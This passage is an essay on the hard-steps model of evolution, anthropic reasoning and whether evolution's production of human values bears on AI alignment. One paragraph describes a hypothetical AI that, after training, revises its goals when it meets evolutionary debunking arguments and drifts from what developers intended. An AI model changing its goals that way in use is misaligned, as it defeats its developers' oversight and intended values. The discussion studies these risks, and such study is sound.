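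The dates are stronger evidence against large numbers of hard steps. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would finish as early as ours is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 0.216, in line with the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's calculation. With twenty steps it is about 1.3%, and with a hundred it is about three in ten billion. Our actual arrival date is only about twice as probable with five steps as with one, but it is nearly seven times as probable with five as with twenty, and almost 1,900 times as probable with five as with fifty. If the model is right, the dates rule out a long series of hard steps, but it is hard to tell from them whether there was one or five.

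Under the model, several hard steps are also unlikely to fall within a short period. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the seventh has just happened. Each of the other six was equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that at least one of them fell in the last six million is about 0.8%.

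### How improbable were the steps?

The number of improbable steps doesn't show how improbable each one was. The chance of a step happening in time could have been one in ten or one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate these chances in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They chose and dated four transitions: life 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence roughly now. They assumed that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total.

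They assumed almost nothing about how long each transition should take, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the few minutes in which a fast-growing bacterium divides to 10^19 years. For each combination of expected times, they calculated how probable the actual dates were. They then divided this by the probability of completing all the transitions before Earth becomes uninhabitable, because otherwise nobody would exist to examine the dates.

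With this correction, the dates are strong evidence against short expected transition times but barely distinguish between very long ones. If a transition took a billion years, its expected time was very probably not as short as a hundred million. But as the expected times grow without limit, the corrected probability of the dates levels off at a positive constant, so an expected time of a trillion years fits our history about as well as one of 10^19 years.

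With all four transitions in the model, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues initially gave an 18% probability that the transition rates are high enough for a planet like Earth to have more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. After they took the dates into account, this fell to 0.03%. The probability that the rates give such a planet a better than one-in-a-trillion chance fell from 39% to 1.4%. Our galaxy has at most about a trillion stars, so on these figures we are probably alone in it.

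Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions. We can't use the dates to tell slow transitions from astronomically slow ones, so the relative probabilities we assign to them at the start barely change. But only very different assumptions would reverse the conclusion. In a model with three transitions, you would have to assume that none has an expected time above 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligent life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a limit is unreasonable when nobody knows how these transitions happened. For example, a chain of 300 amino acids can take more than 10^285 shapes, and before there was life there was no natural selection to favour chains that fold reliably.

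New evidence, especially another case of convergent evolution, could change the result more easily. Multicellular life, for example, may have evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely. The analysis also leaves out SIA, which reverses the conclusion and rules out extremely slow rates.

The power law also implies that if the planets of red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, we should expect to find ourselves on one. These small, dim stars typically last about a trillion years, which would make their planets between ten thousand and ten billion times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes red dwarfs hostile to complex life. Hanson and colleagues derive from the same law that more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no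 planet stays habitable for over 50 billion years. To explain why we are so early, they suggest that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Either suggestion could be right, but the model is less attractive if it needs an extra assumption to explain our date.

### Did life begin quickly?

*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) concludes that the early appearance of life on Earth may be a selection effect and is not a direct measurement of how fast life tends to begin. If it usually takes nearly four billion years to get from the first cells to intelligent observers, only planets where life began early will have such observers. They would therefore find that life began early on their planet even if life does not start easily.

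In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), the astronomer David Kipping calculates how much evidence remains after allowing for this. He compares a fast origin of life with a slow one, relative to T, the length of time Earth stays habitable. The odds in favour of a fast origin are at least T/(2L), where L is the time that passed before the first evidence of life.

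The hard-steps model gives the same formula in the least favourable case for a fast origin, where the step from life to intelligence is also hard. If life starts almost at once, there is only one hard step, and in successful histories it is equally likely to come at any time up to T, so its probability density is 1/T. If the origin of life is hard too, the density for completing both steps at time s is 2s/T². Given that the second step comes at s, the first is equally likely to fall anywhere before s, so the chance that it fell within the first L years is L/s. Multiplying these gives 2L/T², and dividing 1/T by that gives T/(2L).

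With T at about 5.3 billion years, the oldest microfossils, from 3.7 billion years ago, give odds of 3.8 to one. Carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago raise the odds to 8.7 to one. A 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago, which raises them to 13 to one, above the conventional threshold of ten to one for strong evidence. With that date, the odds stay at or above ten to one for any future lifespan Kipping assumes for life on Earth, and even if an unknown civilisation had already arisen in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago. He warns that the 2024 date may not survive scrutiny, and that the conditions on the early Earth may be rare.

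Odds of 13 to one would move someone from 50% to about 93%. This is useful evidence, but someone with good chemical reasons for thinking that life starts very slowly could reasonably remain sceptical. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the date alone would show that life's origin isn't extremely rare only if life had appeared within about five million years of Earth becoming habitable. When they allowed for uncertainty about when life began, they found the record consistent with either a common or a rare origin.

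*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a more basic objection. Whitmire argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, when Earth was just another planet with suitable conditions, and that there is then no selection effect to correct for. But this treats Earth as a planet picked at random, when we are looking at it because we evolved on it.

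### Waiting for oxygen

Carter's argument fails if some feature of the planet or its star delayed evolution. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* (1999), Mario Livio argued that the near-match between the time intelligent life took to evolve and the Sun's lifetime need not mean that civilisations are rare. For example, complex life on land needs an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light, and how long that layer takes to form may depend on the star.

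Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, take this much further and propose that there were no hard steps. Neither humans nor some of our ancestors could have lived on the early Earth. Large animals, for instance, need more oxygen than the air held for most of Earth's history. On their account, each major transition may have followed fairly quickly once the environment allowed it, and we live near the end of Earth's habitable period because that is when the planet became fit for creatures like us. Mills and colleagues also question whether a transition must have been improbable if it happened only once. As the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had pointed out, a trait may look unique only because every other lineage that evolved it has died out. Mills and colleagues present their proposal as a testable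 alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted that model.

Carter had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2007. If Earth has been suitable for large animals for only about a billion years, and will be for about another billion, then evolution has used half of a shorter window, and the estimate returns to one or two hard steps, as in 1983. Besides, bacteria released the oxygen, and the burial of dead organisms kept carbon from recombining with it. If the rise in oxygen depended on a hard step in biology, then the time before it should be counted as time spent waiting for that step.

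Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the idea by adjusting their model so that the last two transitions could not begin until oxygen levels had risen. This made those transitions look much quicker and fast rates more probable. But over 60% of the probability still fell on rates so slow that a planet has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence. As before, this is partly because they started with a very wide range of possible rates.

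In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson distinguishes four kinds of step. An *enable* step requires some condition in the surroundings to change. A *delay* step requires a process to run for a roughly fixed time. In a *try-try* step, evolution searches at a constant rate until it finds a rare solution. Hard steps are try-try steps that take a very long time on average. In a *try-once* step, a system settles permanently into a state that may or may not be the right one.

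Hanson grants that any particular transition could have been an enable or a delay step, but objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain why life began early, why about a billion years remain for life on Earth, why the gaps between major transitions are all roughly that long, or why no civilisation has visibly spread across the sky. On Hanson's estimate, such civilisations arise about once per million galaxies. If no slow search makes them rare, some extremely unlikely try-once step must, and that step may still lie ahead of us.

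The spacing of the transitions is weaker evidence for hard steps than it seems. For the five most popular candidates, Mills and colleagues give an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The hard-steps model predicts equal average gaps, but the gaps in any one history should vary a lot. With five steps, their standard deviation should be about 85% of the average gap, or 0.7 billion years. The candidates are more evenly spaced than the model predicts, perhaps because Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson had proposed even spacing as a criterion for choosing them. The billion years of habitability that remain are better evidence, since the researchers who listed the transitions could not influence that figure.

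Telescopes may eventually help settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

Another approach is to ask what would make a step hard, instead of when it happened. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language were two especially difficult transitions. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the code helps to specify its interpreter. DNA, for example, encodes the molecules that translate it into proteins. The code, the interpreter and the feedback that keeps them matched have to emerge together. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that only a narrow path leads through such a transition, and that populations that stray from it may settle into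 a stable state where nothing more complex develops.

These are close to the two candidates Carter suggested in 1983, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. But the dates don't favour the idea that the genetic code arose through a slow search. All known life inherited the code, so it must be at least as old as the last common ancestor, and Kipping's odds count against a slow start. However, if populations that miss the path to the code get stuck permanently, its origin is closer to a try-once step, and its early date doesn't count against its being improbable.

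### Steps that leave no trace in the dates

Suppose a planet has to complete n hard steps and also pass a try-once step, which succeeds with probability q. Its chance of finishing everything by time t is q times what it would be without the try-once step. Among the planets that succeed, q cancels just as the rates did, so the share that have finished by time t is still (t/T)^n, whether q is 0.9 or one in a billion. Hanson and colleagues say that a try-once step adds nothing to the exponent.

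Shulman and Bostrom concede something similar in a footnote. Perhaps only some early nervous system designs could have led to human-level intelligence, and the first design to appear took over the niches where a rival might have emerged. If nervous systems appear quickly on almost every planet but are usually the wrong kind, few planets will produce intelligence, yet the history of those that do will look quite ordinary. They add that engineers might run into similar dead ends, though people are better than evolution at switching to a new approach.

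Catastrophes can also distort estimates of the number of hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo a transition. Shulman and Bostrom explain in another footnote that if an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms with some innovation, the histories that succeed would tend to be ones that reached the next step before the next impact. They would finish with more time left, so Carter's formula would underestimate the number of hard steps. At plausible rates of catastrophe, the error is smaller than it might seem, because a longer stretch without a disaster also gives the next steps many more chances to happen.

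### Could one accident have fixed our motives?

Carter, Hanson and Snyder-Beattie's group were trying to explain how intelligent beings arise, not what those beings want. Applying their models to motives is an extrapolation, but a worthwhile one, because arguments from evolution to AI alignment depend on how reliably evolution produces particular motives.

Suppose that motives like ours could emerge only through a slow search, and that no observers could have evolved without them. The search would then be one of the hard steps, and there can have been only a few of those. That limit counts against any theory on which human values needed dozens of separate, improbable breakthroughs. It also makes it unlikely that one such breakthrough came after the split from chimpanzees, in addition to a hard step that made us intelligent. If observers could have evolved without these motives, the limit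 doesn't apply, because the motives need not have appeared before observers did. The slow search would then still be unfinished on most inhabited planets.

An early accident is harder to rule out. The genetic code shows how an arbitrary outcome can become permanent. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) points out that life settled on the code very early and can hardly change it now, because a different code would risk garbling every gene. It suggests that other early events may have put life on a nearly fixed course that determined whether and when intelligence would appear. Motives might have become fixed in a similar way. For instance, if later social feelings were built on the bond between mothers and their young in some early mammal, its descendants may have had no easy way to replace that foundation.

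If such an accident happens once on every planet with social animals, it might leave half of these planets with a lineage capable of kindness, or only one in a million. If only kind lineages can produce observers, finding that ours is kind favours neither hypothesis, unless SIA is correct. The dates of the hard steps will also follow the same pattern on both hypotheses. If unkind lineages produce observers just as often, finding kindness here favours the first hypothesis by 500,000 to one. The dates still don't favour either hypothesis, because kind and unkind lineages would take equally long to evolve intelligence.

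## Does it prove anything that evolution gave us values we approve of?

Perhaps our motives can show whether evolution was likely to produce motives like ours, even though the dates of evolution can't. According to the argument from approval, our good opinion of human values is evidence that optimising processes, including AI training, tend to produce good values.

### The only known source of human values

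The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave the sharpest version of the argument in his answer to the question *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI alignment. Pope accepts the premises of the argument from failure, and notes that people also don't generally wirehead, or stimulate their brain's reward circuits directly instead of pursuing anything else. Our values therefore match neither what evolution selected for nor the signals that train each person's brain. Alignment researchers call this kind of mismatch between an outer objective and a learned goal an inner alignment failure.

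Pope adds that only humans have human values, and concludes that such values have only ever come from an inner alignment failure. On this view, developers should spend less effort preventing such failures and more working out how to cause one that leads to values compatible with ours. *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?*, from the same forum, similarly argues that anyone who wants to give an AI human values should start by understanding the process that first produced them.

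Joe Collman replied that inner alignment failure produced some values, which we now call human values, without hitting any target defined beforehand. Collman wrote that if a gun can fire one bullet, it can presumably fire another, but "I won't expect the second bullet to hit the first".

Collman worries that if evolution ran again under similar pressures, many different sets of values might do equally well, and might even lead to similar behaviour for a long time. The best possible world by one set of values could still be very bad by another. Humans also shape the environment in which they evolve and learn, so small early differences between two runs would compound. Collman suggested running a toy evolutionary world twice and checking whether the inhabitants of the first run approve of the second, but doubted that creatures simple enough to simulate could give meaningful answers. If AI systems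 went through something like human evolution, we should expect them to care about each other, and Collman thinks we would be very lucky to end up as their pets.

Another participant, TurnTrout, who had read Pope's unpublished drafts, agreed that most reruns of evolution would not produce human values. But the two of them were interested in how the brain's reward system gives rise to one person's values during a lifetime, and neither was proposing to rerun evolution. In Pope's theory, a person's values are a bargain between many fairly simple circuits that favor different things. You have circuits for thinking about dogs because you have met dogs, and those circuits push you towards a future that still has dogs in it. This would explain why people want a varied future that keeps much of the present, and why they can come to value new things as they encounter them.

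If the theory is right, values should not depend much on the details of the process that forms them. TurnTrout imagined someone who grew up finding scuttling spiders rewarding instead of small fluffy animals. The spider-loving and animal-loving versions of this person could get along well enough, and might agree to fill one part of the galaxy with bunnies and another with spiders.

This is a better argument, but it now depends on a theory of learning rather than on the fact that we approve of our values. Researchers would have to test that theory on actual brains, and TurnTrout conceded that the discussion hadn't settled how anyone would know it was right. The spider example also changes very little about the person. Both versions have a human brain, grew up among humans and know how to bargain, whereas a rerun of evolution could change all of these.

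### Two descriptions of one fact

The premise that only humans have human values is true by definition. Much of the argument from approval is guaranteed in the same way, though how much depends on how you describe the evidence.

Any species that reflects on its values can say that evolution gave it values it approves of. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street imagines that we had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel that circumstances called for killing offspring that weren't theirs, and females would hold no grudge against a male who had killed their young and would soon welcome his advances. If such creatures learned to reflect on their values, their considered moral views would presumably somewhat resemble these feelings. They could then say, as we can, that evolution had given them excellent values. Approving of our evolved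 values is equally likely whether evolution usually produces kindness or almost never does, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Adding that our values are good doesn't strengthen the argument if "good" means that we approve of them, because each species judges by the values it has. Collman calls the way game theory keeps human values good "largely circular". People tend to regard whatever works in their society as good because believing this benefits them, and if uniformity came to work better, they would learn to prefer it.

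A species might not approve of its own values. People regret their tempers and prejudices, and a species could hate most of its own instincts. But the likelihood ratio is 1 as long as the evidence is equally probable on both hypotheses. If nine in ten kind species approve of their own values, and so do nine in ten cruel ones, we learn nothing about how common kindness is by finding that we approve of ours.

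Alternatively, you could say that evolution produced minds that care about strangers and other species. This claim is about a particular trait, and it would have been false if we had turned out differently. The lion philosopher might find that lions care about neither. Since some observers could find the claim false, it may be informative that we find it true.

### Ninety per cent or one per cent

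To estimate how informative it is that evolution gave us values we approve of, this original calculation uses arbitrary figures and extends the method Shulman and Bostrom used for echolocation to a trait they did not discuss. Suppose that either 90% or 1% of intelligent species come to care about strangers and other species, and that you initially think these hypotheses are equally likely. You then notice that your own species does care.

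Under SSA, with all evolved observers as the reference class, you had a 90% chance of belonging to a caring species on the first hypothesis and 1% on the second. This 90-to-one ratio raises your credence in "common" from 50% to about 99%.

If the reference class contains only observers whose species share the trait, everyone in it belongs to a caring species under both hypotheses. The ratio is then 1, so your credence stays at 50%.

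SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in your position. If both hypotheses imply a million civilisations of equal size, 900,000 of them care about strangers on the first hypothesis and 10,000 on the second, so the ratio is again 90 to one. But if the hypothesis on which concern is rare implied ninety times as many civilisations as the other, both would imply the same number of caring ones, and SIA would leave your credence at 50%.

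Population size complicates the argument under SSA, which draws observers at random rather than species. Caring species might have larger populations, perhaps because they fight fewer wars. If each had ten times as many members as an uncaring species, most observers could belong to caring species even where such species were fairly uncommon. Caring species would contain about 99% of observers on the first hypothesis and 9% on the second. This partial selection effect lowers the ratio from 90 to about 11, and your credence from 99% to 92%.

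The narrow reference class is hard to justify. Reflective lions could also wonder how common caring is, just as we can wonder how many species kill their rivals' young, so we can't limit the class to caring species on the grounds that only they would ask. The lions would be observers even if they never wondered about it. If we left them out for being unlike us, it is hard to see why we should keep observers whose planets have no echolocating animals. Without those observers, the existence of bats would not be evidence of anything either. Bostrom rejected the narrowest classes because they would stop ordinary evidence from counting.

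So concern for strangers seems to be more like echolocation than like intelligence. Every observer belongs to an intelligent species by definition, but observers can exist on a planet where nothing echolocates. Likewise, it seems that a species could have telescopes and a theory of evolution without caring about strangers or other species. This is less obvious for strangers than for echolocation, because science takes a great deal of cooperation, and a species that can cooperate on that scale may already be some way towards caring about strangers. Concern for other species is the safer example, since it is harder to see why science would require it.

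### The length of an elephant's nose

We ask about concern for strangers because we have some of it and are proud of it. Pride didn't lead us to choose echolocation as an example, since humans don't echolocate.

*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver 2007) describes a mistake of this kind in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Some scientists believed that animals tend to get smarter over time, and their best evidence was a chart of relative brain size over the past 200 million years, based on Harry Jerison's measurements of skulls. The line leading to humans climbs steeply. But Jerison had plotted brain size because humans have the highest value, and a trait chosen because it is extreme in a living animal is almost bound to show a rising trend in that animal's ancestors.

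Lineweaver drew the same chart for noses, using a "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length. The ancestors of elephants show an equally impressive rise in this quotient, but nobody would conclude that evolution generally tends towards trunks. Humans also have unusually small olfactory lobes, the part of the brain that handles smell, and the same reasoning would imply that evolution generally shrinks them. Most of the lineages that split from ours kept roughly the same relative brain size. The exceptions include dolphins, birds, and the group that contains hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver attributes these exceptions largely to genetic machinery inherited from ancestors they share with us.

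Choosing the trait after noticing it in ourselves doesn't directly change the 90-to-one ratio in the calculation about kindness. On each hypothesis, the probability that our species has the trait is the same whether or not we thought of the trait beforehand. But choosing the trait this way should make us suspicious of the even starting odds. Nobody would give a 50% chance to the hypothesis that 90% of intelligent species keep dogs and write love songs. The more closely we fit the description of a trait to ourselves, the less likely it is, before we look, that most other species have it too. If we started with a one-in-a-thousand credence that the trait was common, the same ratio would raise it only to about 8%. Concern for strangers is a much more general trait than keeping dogs, though it is hard to say what the right starting odds are.

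The more serious problem arises when someone picks an admirable trait and concludes that evolution tends to produce good values in general. Suppose ten traits matter morally, and (again using arbitrary figures) each independently has a 90% chance of turning out well on an optimistic hypothesis and a 20% chance on a pessimistic one. If you look through the ten for one that turned out well, you are almost certain to find one on the optimistic hypothesis and have an 89% chance on the pessimistic one, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

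To learn more, you would have to count all ten traits. Humans care about strangers to some extent, but we have also enjoyed public executions and hated our neighbours for belonging to the wrong religion. If five of the ten traits had turned out well and five badly, the evidence would favour the *pessimistic* hypothesis by about 18 to one. A real count would need an agreed list of traits, and the traits would not be independent, so I wouldn't put any weight on the 18. Still, one admirable trait can favour the optimistic hypothesis even if the whole record favours the pessimistic one.

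Lineweaver's remedy is to choose branches of the tree of life without regard to whether they have the trait, and count how many evolved it independently. We can't do this for the values of intelligent species, because we know of only one. Other animals are some guide to what natural selection can produce. Besides the lions, Street mentions bonobos, which have sex with many partners in all sorts of circumstances, and social insects, which might care about the welfare of the whole community and hardly at all about their own survival. This variety is a reason to doubt that 90% of intelligent species would share any particular value of ours, although none of these animals has reflected on what it values.

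Shared ancestry would also weaken any evidence from kindness in other animals, as it weakens the evidence from octopus intelligence. If dolphins turned out to care about strangers, it might be because of something they and we inherited from a common ancestor, which life on another planet would not have.

### Can evolved approval vouch for itself?

The calculation used a description that a lion could also understand instead of the word "good". But people who make the argument from approval usually want to say that our values really are good, and they can only rely on our own judgement for that. Evolutionary debunking arguments are a family of philosophical objections to relying on that judgement.

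Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Baobabs may still be native to Australia, but you no longer have any reason to think so, because the pill makes you equally likely to hold the belief whether it is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). If natural selection would have made us approve of whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, then our approval of our values is likewise no evidence that they are good.

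This is a different problem from an observation selection effect, although it leads to the same ratio of 1. A selection effect concerns which observers exist to look at the evidence. The pill would be just as much of a problem if the universe contained only one civilisation and that civilisation had been certain to arise.

Street's version is a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She begins with evidence that selection has influenced what we value. People in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks we should punish people for being altruistic. You would expect this pattern if selection had favoured attitudes that helped people survive and raise children. Chimpanzees also seem to have simpler versions of some of these attitudes.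 Selection probably acted on basic inclinations, such as the urge to protect one's young, and these inclinations then shaped the judgements people make on reflection.

Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our values is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street thinks we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. If there is a relation, the obvious candidate is that perceiving moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, as perceiving predators did. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. The judgement that you should help those who help you was useful because it got people to return favours, just as a reflex is useful because it gets your hand off a hot surface. The judgement would have been just as useful if it were false, so the explanation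 doesn't need moral truths.

The most natural reply for a realist is that we can revise the attitudes we inherited. People have criticised them for thousands of years, and perhaps this reflection tracks something independent of evolution. We rely on reflection in other subjects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* mention the biologist E. O. Wilson, who suggested that genetic algorithms underwrite moral and theological reflection but assumed that his own scientific reasoning was free of them. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a related response. If Street's argument refutes realism about what we have reason to do, it should also refute realism about what we have reason to believe, which is much harder to give up.

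The reply is especially relevant to concern for strangers. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) defend the objectivity of ethics against Street. Selection easily explains selfishness and favouritism towards one's family, but it is much harder to see how it would produce equal concern for everybody. They conclude that evolution undermines the case for partiality but not the principle of universal benevolence. If they are right, any sufficiently reflective species may be able to reach concern for strangers by reasoning, which is a reason to give "common" better starting odds.

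Street answers that we can correct our moral attitudes only by relying on those same attitudes. When you reflect on a moral belief, you test it against your other moral beliefs, and if selection distorted most of those, they are as suspect as the belief you are testing. McKay, in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise argues that moral reflection depends on a grasp of moral properties that evolved before we could reflect. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) objects to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that if evolution discredits partiality, it also discredits our conviction that suffering is bad, and without that conviction universal benevolence has little left to recommend. If they can defend the conviction, their argument against partiality fails. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*,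 still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones, but is more sceptical overall, partly because equally capable thinkers disagree.

The argument from approval gains little however this dispute turns out. Street thinks that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. In that case we may be right to approve of our values, but the lions may be equally right to approve of theirs, and every species can make the same claim. If realism is true and reflection doesn't track the moral truth, our approval isn't evidence of anything. If reflection does track it, our approval is some evidence that our values are good, but that is due to reflection rather than evolution. An AI that reasons well might reach the same conclusions, but we would need a further argument that it would act on them.

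Reflection could also cause problems. Dale and Saad point out that an AI capable of following debunking arguments might revise its values in response. If a system that had seemed aligned first encountered these arguments after training, it could change its goals while in use. Developers might try to teach it which debunking arguments to accept, such as those against favouring one's own species, but the AI might apply the lesson too broadly and also stop treating friends and family as important.

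### If kindness were common

Suppose the argument from approval succeeds as far as it can, and 90% of intelligent species care about strangers and other species. It still wouldn't follow that optimising processes usually produce what their designers intend.

A process can reliably produce one outcome without letting anyone choose a different one. If 90% of evolved species were kind, that figure would be the frequency with which evolution produces kindness. An AI developer chooses a goal beforehand and needs to know how often training will produce it. Training might give systems the intended goal nine times in ten or one time in a hundred, and kindness could be common among evolved species in either case. Unless there is some reason to expect the two frequencies to be related, learning the first shouldn't change our estimate of the second.

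Developers who want an AI to be kind might reply that kindness *is* their target, so they only need to set up training that leads to it. This is close to Pope's proposal, and it could work if AI training resembled the process that made humans kind in whatever respects turn out to matter. But the AI would also need to be kind to us. We are another species to it, and humans have been much less reliably kind to other species than to each other.

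If natural selection was optimising for anything, it was reproductive success, and caring about whales doesn't seem to increase that. If nine in ten intelligent species cared about their equivalent of whales, it would be because evolution kept missing its objective in the same direction. Developers could perhaps plan around such a consistent failure, but it wouldn't be evidence that training will give an AI the goals they intended.

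## Would any species able to ask this have to be cooperative?

The 90%-or-1% calculation assumed that an uncaring species could discover evolution about as easily as a caring one, which may be wrong. Building a data centre requires many individuals to work together. If only creatures that care about strangers can cooperate on that scale, every species that discusses AI alignment will care about strangers. Our own kindness would then be poor evidence about how often evolution produces kindness.

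This argument relies on four claims. To discuss alignment, a species needs science and advanced technology. To get those, many individuals have to pool their knowledge and divide up the work. They will do that on a large enough scale only if they cooperate with others outside their families. And they will cooperate outside their families only if they care about others for their own sake. If only the last claim is false, any species able to discuss alignment must still be cooperative, but its members need not care about others for their own sake.

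### How strict would the filter have to be?

If caring merely helps a species develop science, our own kindness is still evidence. It stops being evidence only when caring is nearly a requirement for science. Suppose, again with arbitrary figures, that a caring intelligent species is k times as likely as an uncaring one to develop science. If a share p of intelligent species care, the caring share of the scientific ones is pk/(pk + 1 − p). Under SSA, this has the same effect as giving caring species k times the population, so the likelihood ratio again falls from 90 to about 11 when k is 10. It falls to about 2 when k is 100, and to about 1.1 when k is 1,000.

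Under SIA, the ratio stays at 90 however large k is, provided that both hypotheses imply equally many intelligent species. The ratio depends on how many observers in caring scientific species each hypothesis implies, and the filter reduces both numbers by the same proportion. So the strictness of the filter matters mainly to people who accept SSA.

### Can anyone do science alone?

Science seems to depend heavily on cooperation. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus lists the capacity to profit from a social division of labour among the abilities that set humans apart on Earth, along with abstract thought and endlessly flexible communication. Other animals learn, use tools and solve problems, but none spends its life on a trade such as lens grinding while others grow its food. Dornhaus suspects that the human brain grew through sexual selection,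 like a peacock's tail. If so, a species could become very clever without first becoming cooperative, but if its members never shared what they learned, each generation would have to start again.

Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* comes close to stating the filter when it says that complex societies would be impossible without cooperation, and that the same probably goes for technologically advanced aliens, whatever their social structure. The article also suggests how tolerance might help technology develop. Females of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an ancestor of ours from more than four million years ago, chose their own partners, which on this account made the males less aggressive and the groups more stable. Such groups tolerated outsiders better and adopted new tools more readily. The story is plausible, but it comes from the one lineage on Earth that we know passed through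 the filter, so it can't show that a less tolerant lineage would have failed.

Other pressures may also favour cooperation. The first species to develop technology probably takes over its planet, which favours species whose members live in groups and learn well from each other. Large projects are vulnerable to free riders, so a society that undertakes them needs norms against shirking, and anyone who delegates work has a reason to value honesty. A species that builds nuclear weapons without learning to restrain its wars may not survive long enough to consider the risks of AI.

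The obvious exception to the filter is a species with no strangers in it. Dornhaus notes that insect colonies reach collective decisions much as a brain does, and that some weed, farm other arthropods and control the temperature of their nests. Chorost (2015), in *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?*, asks whether evolution on another planet could produce a society like this with long-term memory and a civilisation. Ants haven't developed one in over a hundred million years on Earth. That might be because their kind of cooperation can't support science, or just because their brains are tiny.

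### Observers and their descendants

If pressures like these apply everywhere, we should be able to predict something about what aliens value. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler thinks this is no harder than modelling how fast aliens would spread through space, which researchers already do. The question matters to Buhler because other civilisations may eventually settle our part of the universe if we don't, so how bad human extinction would be depends partly on whether they would do anything worthwhile with it.

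Buhler also claims that expansion into space favours some values over others. A civilisation that wants to spread for its own sake will probably settle more of the universe than one that regards its own presence on other planets as pollution. Buhler expects the same effect to be stronger among factions within a civilisation, unless somebody locks in the civilisation's values early on. After a long period of expansion, the most powerful agents would therefore tend to be those that most want to expand.

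It isn't clear how strong this effect would be, because agents with very different aims could all decide to grab territory first and pursue their goals later. An agent that wants to fill a galaxy with happy people has nearly as much reason to hurry as one that only wants the territory. The effect would be strongest for values that forbid a necessary step in expanding, because agents can't postpone acting on those values until later.

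Either way, this selection acts mostly on a civilisation's descendants. Humans have no colonies on other planets, so a contest in space between those who expand and those who stay at home can't have shaped the values we have now. We would be here to ask about those values whichever side later won. Alien visitors may have been through much more of this selection than we have, since the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, whose book Robin Hanson discusses in Overcoming Bias' *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, expects any aliens we meet to be well ahead of us technologically. The argument from approval, though, concerns aliens who have only just begun to wonder about AI.

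### Cooperating without caring

Suppose that science does need large-scale cooperation. Whether the filter also guarantees kindness depends on how species come to cooperate.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024), like *Against Coercion*, traces morality to the need to cooperate, which other species may share. A commenter on *the curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms to explain why the pressure to cooperate should be widespread. Genes spread locally, so an animal tends to meet others that behave as it does, and to meet them repeatedly. A cooperative animal therefore often benefits from others' cooperation. The commenter doubts that this applies to a powerful AI, which would have little reason to expect its choices to match ours.

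*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), by the biologist Martin Nowak, gives conditions under which helping can spread when it lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b. Among relatives, b/c must be greater than 1/r, where r is the share of genes they have in common through descent. For full siblings r is 1/2, so b must be more than twice c. Among partners who meet again with probability w, b/c must exceed 1/w. Where animals help those with a good reputation, b/c must exceed 1/q, where q is the chance of knowing the other's reputation. None of these conditions depends on how the helper feels, so a creature that helped because it had calculated the returns correctly could satisfy them as well as one that cared about its neighbours.

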